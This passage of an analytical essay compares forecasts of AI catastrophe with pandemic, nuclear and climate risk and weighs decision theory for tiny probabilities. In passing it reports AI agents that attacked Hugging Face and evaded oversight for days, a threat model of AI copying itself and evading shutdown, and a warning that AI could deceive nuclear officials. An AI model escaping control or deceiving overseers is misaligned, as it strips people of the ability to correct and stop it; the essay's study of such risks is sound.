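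The events of 2026 support the human-failings argument's diagnosis better than its remedy. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack with methods it already knew about. But OpenAI didn't take those precautions, despite having money, skilled staff and years of public warnings about escaping agents. If a company in that position makes such mistakes, we should plan for others to make them too, including with systems that can do far more damage. A good plan would require research into what those systems could do once somebody had been careless, and the human-failings argument was supposed to make that research unnecessary.

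## How likely an AI catastrophe is judged to be, beside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

There haven't been any AI catastrophes, so researchers can't estimate their probability from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Instead, they ask people for their estimates. Axios quotes a common complaint that these people are "just giving you their gut feeling." That is a fair criticism of many of the estimates, but some researchers have tried to get better ones by making people explain their forecasts and paying them for good ones.

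### The 2022 tournament

The most careful comparison of AI with other threats comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams and could revise their forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

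Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute, and Bridget Williams did the same for pathogens. The median forecasts for the years up to 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists in that threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, engineered or natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
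| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction. Their medians imply, very roughly, an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear catastrophe and less than 1% for a catastrophic pandemic.

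The ranking also depends on the time frame. For the years up to 2030, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 50 times lower. For the years up to 2050, the figures were 1.83% and 0.73%. Someone who used these forecasts to set priorities for the next few years would order them very differently from someone who cared about the whole century.

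AI specialists were far more worried than the superforecasters. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Their 2100 figure is nearly six times the superforecasters', while nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, only twice the superforecasters' figure. These figures are medians, and individual estimates varied widely. For extinction from AI by 2100, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

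The pathogen figures are the least reliable in the table. The organisers feared that discussing these questions could suggest ways to cause harm, so they kept them out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey, without debate. Only seven specialists answered them at the end.

People often misquote the bottom row. The 6% and 1% are for extinction from any cause, but many accounts attach them to AI.

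### Two older estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that misaligned AI had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

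Ord and the superforecasters both put AI first for the very worst outcomes, but they ordered the other threats differently. Ord rated engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord also counts a permanent collapse even if millions survive, which the tournament doesn't. His broader definition could explain some of the gap between his 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it can't explain the different order of the other threats.

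The number that journalists cite most often comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In one question, they asked respondents to suppose that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%.

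The 5% is not quite a chance of extinction, because it is conditional on somebody building the machines and has no deadline. It also covers any "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction only as an example, so a respondent who feared a permanent dictatorship could have answered 5% without expecting anyone to die.

### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the slow scenario, the median expert put the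 probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk for the century at 6%. Even the figures for the rapid scenario are well below those of the people who raised the alarm in September. Hubinger's figure for the death of everyone within a decade is more than twice the median expert's figure for a lesser disaster by 2050. The panel answered about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and some members may have changed their minds since.

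In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The 2026 panel is a different group of people, so comparing the two does not necessarily show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

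Although the panel's figures for catastrophe were low, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public only 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Another recent study produced much more alarming headlines, mostly because its threshold for catastrophe was lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophic" covered any of three outcomes: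 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina caused enough damage to meet the financial threshold, and a million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of the toll that would count in the tournament.

Side by side, the estimates for AI look like this:

| Source | Who answered, and when | What counted | Time span | Estimate |
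|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | One philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 10% |
| Hadshar | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 2.13% |
| Hadshar | 30 AI specialists, 2022 | The same | To 2100 | 12% |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" result, if machines outdo people at everything | Long run | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm | To 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
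| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Only the tournament and the 2026 panel defined the outcome in the same way, so an average of the whole column would not give the probability of any single outcome.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only 3% of AI researchers had named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The figure comes from a University College London team that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation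 and job losses.

This figure is a share of researchers, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability. Either could change without the other, so this figure does not refute the 5%, although some people have read it that way. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI ends in extinction and a 95% chance that it floods elections with lies. If each were asked for a single worry, all 100 might name the lies and none extinction, but their median probability of extinction would still be 5%. If instead three of the 100 were certain of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, 3% would name it and the median probability would be zero.

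The headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) therefore claims more than the survey showed. People can worry about a risk without ranking it first. Many homeowners insure against fire, for example, though most wouldn't name it as their biggest worry about their house.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities explains that open questions also favour whatever comes to mind first. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction this century, about 7% included AI. But in a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Statement on AI Risk when the pollster read it to them, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Similarly, 77% of the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)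 agreed with the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The 3% also depends on how the London team drew its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The 10.4% is an upper limit, because the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%, so some answers must have counted more than once. The team might well have counted a researcher's fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus as malicious use.

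Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the same researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse. Most AI researchers apparently aren't preoccupied with extinction, or at least weren't in the summer of 2024, when the team did the survey. That was before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two years before AI agents attacked an outside company.

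### Who answers, and how researchers put the question

About 15% of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded. Some of the others may have thought the subject was silly, and some who were very worried may have been too busy working on it. Nobody knows which way their absence skewed the result. The large sample of 2,778 doesn't solve this problem, because collecting more answers doesn't make the people who choose to respond more representative.

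Who is surveyed matters even more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, participants rated their agreement with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A survey's average could fall almost anywhere between these figures, depending on how many respondents came from each group. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but most of them chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing.

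The tournament had a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks are probably not typical of their professions.

The wording of a question can also change the answers a lot. AI Impacts asked one group of its respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

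In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to such numbers, but the institute hadn't tested this. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director admitted that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

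Some respondents to the AI Impacts survey objected to its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich would have preferred a careful risk analysis to questions about how much to worry. These objections are reasonable, since people who have to explain how everyone would die may notice difficulties they would miss if they only gave a percentage. But the tournament did require explanations, and its AI specialists still arrived at 3%.

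Forecasts of nuclear war have the same faults. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Two years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a higher chance, 1.83%, to a nuclear disaster some 80 times larger by 2050, and the five extra years can't explain the difference. The two groups of superforecasters weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that skilled forecasters can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, even for weapons that have existed since 1945.

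### What the forecasters got wrong

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

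Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a forecasting round that opened on 20 April 2026. Participants predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Every group's median was between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

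The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI's abilities, but the tournament's results don't support the conclusion that they are also closer to the truth about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. When the institute compared each person's short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk, it found a correlation close to zero.

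This makes sense if extinction depends on much more than AI capabilities, as it does in Carlsmith's argument. A person could predict every benchmark score and still misjudge whether the systems will seek power, whether people will notice in time, or whether anyone would survive. Forecasters also learn of their mistakes about benchmarks within a year or two, whereas nobody has ever learned from a wrong forecast of human extinction.

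The tournament also provides a rough measure of how much the error about capabilities matters. Afterwards, the organisers told participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered then raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters were wrong about whether AGI was coming and corrected for that, their estimate would still be about a sixth of the specialists'.

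A different group forecast AI capabilities much more accurately. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that the median forecast in one survey about 2025 was close to the actual results on most tests of AI's ability to do AI research. Three-quarters of respondents also put the chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%. Their accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are a good reason to listen to them about next year's models, but don't show whether they are right about what would happen after human-level AI arrived.

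Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with money on offer for persuasive reasons, barely changed either side's views. The organisers had hoped it would bring the two sides together. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

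In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried half put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical half put it at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, according to Karger, but they hardly converged. He had hoped to find an event before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but the best candidate would have narrowed the gap by about one percentage point.

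One of those events has since become more topical. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They said that such a finding would lead them to raise their estimate of the danger about tenfold, to 1%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at getting around oversight for a few days, but they ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

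The two halves agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Each thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried half gave a 40% chance of extinction or a comparably terrible result from AI, and the sceptical half gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come.

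### Threats with a record and a threat without one

Pandemics have killed the most people of the four risks. The Black Death may have killed around a tenth of the world's people in the 14th century, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Teams in the tournament looked at how often a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, and most often put the chance at about 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If nothing had changed, that would mean a 20% to 24% chance of another such pandemic by 2100. This gave forecasters a starting point, and most went lower because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health, though they could disagree about how much lower to go.

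Nuclear weapons have killed far fewer people than pandemics, perhaps 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but existing arsenals could kill hundreds of millions and could be used within an hour. No AI system acting against human control has caused mass death. AI's critics point to deaths in wars and deaths that led to lawsuits, but these involved products that people misused, designed badly or trusted too much. The best-documented escape by an AI system killed nobody.

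Climate change is also well documented, but it is hard to compare with the other risks. The tournament's participants forecast temperatures and the cost of green technology, but they gave no probability of a climate catastrophe on the same scale as the others. The World Health Organization expects warming to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernourishment. That is about 5 million deaths over 20 years, far fewer than 10% of humanity within five years, so a definition of catastrophe based on that threshold can exclude a disaster that unfolds slowly.

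The evidence that pandemics, nuclear war and climate change can kill millions is much better than the evidence that runaway AI can. This is a strong reason to take the older threats at least as seriously as AI over the next few years, and the superforecasters' figures for 2030 reflect it. It is a weaker reason over several decades, because every new danger starts without a record, just as nuclear weapons had never killed anybody in 1940.

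A short period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose nuclear war had a 5% chance of breaking out in every year since 1945. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would be under 2%, so the annual risk was probably lower than 5%. Capable AI agents have been in wide use for only about two years. Even if they carried an alarming 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of two years without one would be 81%. The agents in use during those years were also weaker than the ones people are worried about.

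But the lack of a past AI catastrophe isn't evidence of danger either. Many feared technologies never killed large numbers of people, and no one can tell from that lack alone whether AI will be one of them. People have to judge that from arguments about motives, means and defences, which is why their estimates vary so much more for AI than for nuclear war.

### Where the threats overlap

AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons may contribute to the same disaster, although the comparison so far treats them as separate risks. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to design a virus that kills a billion people, a forecaster could count the deaths under pandemics, AI or both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of their categories. Their experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with sensible precautions in place, and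 adding those chances together would give more than 120%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that engineered pandemics have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and AI has a 5% chance, and that both figures include the same 3% chance of a pandemic that AI helped to create. The combined risk is then 6%, not the 9% given by adding the two figures. It would also be a mistake to move money away from pandemics because AI is the bigger threat, since more than half of the AI risk in this example comes from pandemics. Faster vaccines and checks on who orders synthetic DNA would reduce both risks.

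Williams found a hint of this in the tournament. Biology experts estimated a higher overall risk from pathogens than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states. One explanation she offers is that the experts were thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, including an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

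These risks also affect one another in other ways. Nuclear powers might rush AI into military use during a war, and Karger notes that the worried forecasters would raise their estimates of AI risk if two great powers fought for a year. RAND's researchers warned that AI could deceive the officials who control nuclear weapons. Climate change and changes in land use may help new diseases emerge. AI might also prevent some of these disasters, for example by speeding up the search for vaccines, but a forecast of the deaths AI causes doesn't include that benefit.

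The 2026 panel tried to estimate how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming involved in so much else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought that war and disease would remain serious dangers regardless of AI. Their answers depend partly on what they counted as an AI catastrophe.

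Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. But when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, participants also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything on these risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as a smaller problem than nuclear risk but a more neglected one.

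## Whether uncertain probabilities of a very large loss should decide priorities

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. One will certainly save 1,000 people. The other lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves

0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200

lives on average, so a government that goes by expected value should choose it. If the extinction programme lowers the chance by only one in ten million, the average falls to 820 lives, and the government should save the 1,000. The two programmes are equally good when the reduction is about 1.2 in ten million.

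Nobody can measure a difference that small. If the chance of extinction were 5% without the programme, we would have to observe roughly 25 trillion worlds with it, and as many without it, to distinguish its effect clearly from chance. Experts can't reliably estimate the difference either. The forecasts of nuclear war suggested that even skilled forecasters can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, a difference about 82,000 times as large as the break-even figure.

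### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

The government needs to know how much its programme would reduce p(doom), not only how high p(doom) is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks the programme would remove a hundred-thousandth of that chance expects a reduction of one in a million. So does someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and thinks the programme would remove a thousandth of it. A person who is sure that extinction is coming and that nothing can stop it should save the 1,000.

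The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), suggested 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound on a plausible probability that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would have killed everyone, the spending would save 82,000 lives on average, at about $12,000 each. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, cites a 2019 estimate that a charity distributing mosquito nets prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710. At the lower bound, then, nets save about three times as many people for the same money. At 1 in 10,000, AI spending would cost about $1,200 a life, a third as much as nets. Greaves and MacAskill were also counting future generations, which would change the comparison again.

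A programme meant to lower the risk of extinction could also raise it. Research that makes AI easier to control might also make it more useful, which would encourage companies to build it faster. Suppose the extinction programme has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it then lowers the risk by only one in ten million, which is equivalent to saving 820 lives, fewer than the certain programme saves.

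It isn't clear how much prevention forecasters assume when they give a p(doom). A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's work compared AI with asteroids. We can estimate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if people did nothing, and then ask how much a plan to deflect them would help. AI has no natural equivalent of doing nothing, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

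### The reliability objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

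Statisticians call the past cases used to make an estimate a reference class. For the risk from AI, people have suggested the extinctions of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us work out whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. No one has a theory of technical progress and politics that would support similar estimates of the risk from AI. Carlsmith estimated that risk by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, but each probability was his own judgement.

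These probabilities therefore have to come from judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe them as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even in the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses from 0% to almost 100% and declines to make a prediction.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that her estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that she would score worse than a forecaster who always gave the true probability, and under another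 rule we would need about a trillion.

They also think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants the government to restrict AI has to justify the probability of harm they cite, not just guess it.

The reliability objection is persuasive against anyone who treats 3% as meaningfully different from 1% or 6%. But it doesn't support a very low estimate, which would need past cases or a theory just as much as a high one would. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader reasonably asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so unreliable, since their claim is also a prediction about the long-term effects of an unprecedented technology.

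A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide how to spend its money. If it saves the 1,000, it makes the same choice as someone who relies on expected value and concludes that the extinction programme would reduce the risk by less than 1.2 in ten million. Its officials may have other reasons, such as thinking they owe more to people in known danger or refusing to pay for benefits that nobody can check. Those reasons are respectable, but officials would have to defend them openly, because ignorance of the probability doesn't favour either programme.

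Not knowing the probability of a very large loss doesn't justify setting it at 1%. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad accuses people who argue this way of assigning a substantial probability to a strong claim without giving new evidence for it. He says we could do the same for any number of horrors, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them contradict one another.

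Yetter-Chappell replied that he had used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols were far less credible than the claims at issue. His arithmetic is correct, but someone still has to argue for the 1%, as people have at least tried to do for AI. Nobody has any evidence for the carols, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence that capable systems will evade control to reach a goal.

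### Pascal's mugging

Some philosophers object to letting tiny probabilities decide anything, even when we know them exactly. Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted he had no satisfactory answer. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue.

In a thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a larger sum the next day. Pascal refuses. Raising the offer doesn't help, because the more money the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes he will pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any number of extra happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy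 day to Pascal. On average, Pascal would gain 100 days and lose one. He can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal lowers his probability as the mugger offers more money, but the trick works because he stops doing so when the mugger offers magic. If he had kept halving it each time the offer doubled, no offer would have been better than the one before. People who argue about AI can make the same mistake when they move from a catastrophe to extinction, and then to the loss of trillions of future lives, without asking whether the evidence is equally good at each stage.

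It is difficult to justify simply ignoring tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good deal, so you accept. He then offers 100 years at about 99.8%, and keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night, having traded your extra year for less than one chance in a billion trillion of an unimaginably long life.

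Each swap looked reasonable, but together they lead to a terrible result. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something big enough. It may be timid, sometimes turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

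Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, at least for moral choices. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would save the person, and Wilkinson says he shares that intuition. But he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

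He also argues that the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how valuable the world can be, so that extra lives matter less as the total approaches it. But since past lives count towards the total, how much we should risk to save people today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant to a donor's choice between charities.

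*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, suggests that people can stop using formal decision theory when it leads to paradoxes, since they managed without it for most of history. On this view, Pascal can refuse to hand over his wallet. The view is less helpful to the government with two programmes, because a probability of one in ten million doesn't so obviously lead to a paradox.

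People who ignore small probabilities also disagree about where to set the limit. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, suggested ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, and that Émile Borel later suggested 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets the limit at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. All three limits would let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet. But at the government's break-even probability of about 1 in 8 million, Condorcet's and Borel's limits would let the government ignore the extinction programme, while Monton's wouldn't.

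The answer also depends on how we divide the work. Suppose 10,000 grants each lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Together they lower it by one in a thousand and save 8.2 million lives on average. If every donor ignores probabilities below one in a million, nobody funds any of them.

### Is AI risk a mugging?

Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Even the superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. One programme changes that chance by only a small amount, but people often act on differences of that size. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which is also very unlikely to change the result.

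Donating to prevent an AI disaster differs from voting because a voter knows that enough votes will decide an election, while a donor doesn't know that enough grants would prevent the disaster. The grants might all go to research that doesn't work. The programme to prevent extinction also has no track record, whereas helmets are known to prevent injuries.

A better reason to think that the government isn't being mugged is that a mugger can raise his offer without limit, whereas the stake can't exceed 8.2 billion lives if we count only the people alive today. A chance of less than 1 in 8.2 billion of saving them all is worth less than saving one life for certain. The problem becomes much more serious once the calculation includes a vast number of future people. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes such a mugging, in which a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term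 future to get a free pint.

### Price's low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) develops the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He and Connelly had put this principle to *Nature* a year earlier. He thinks it needs a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he suggests using his title.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at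 first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after one NASA official said he was appalled and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April.

NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was nearer 1 in 100. Price thinks AI should be much safer than either figure, because it could kill eight billion people instead of a shuttle crew of seven. He compares it with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in every 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could end our species.

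Price also argues that the two sides don't have an equal burden of proof. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room investigates many false alarms because missing a heart attack could be fatal, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a real threat of extinction would be worse than either mistake, so Price expects much stronger evidence from people who dismiss the danger than from people who want us to take it seriously, even if both are experts.

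Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has solid probabilities for AI. Price says nobody had them for *Challenger* either, since there had been no large trials, and that we have to use rough estimates whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The second objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, a frightening enough story could stop us from doing almost anything. Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry in general, and he would rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones. But he says it doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

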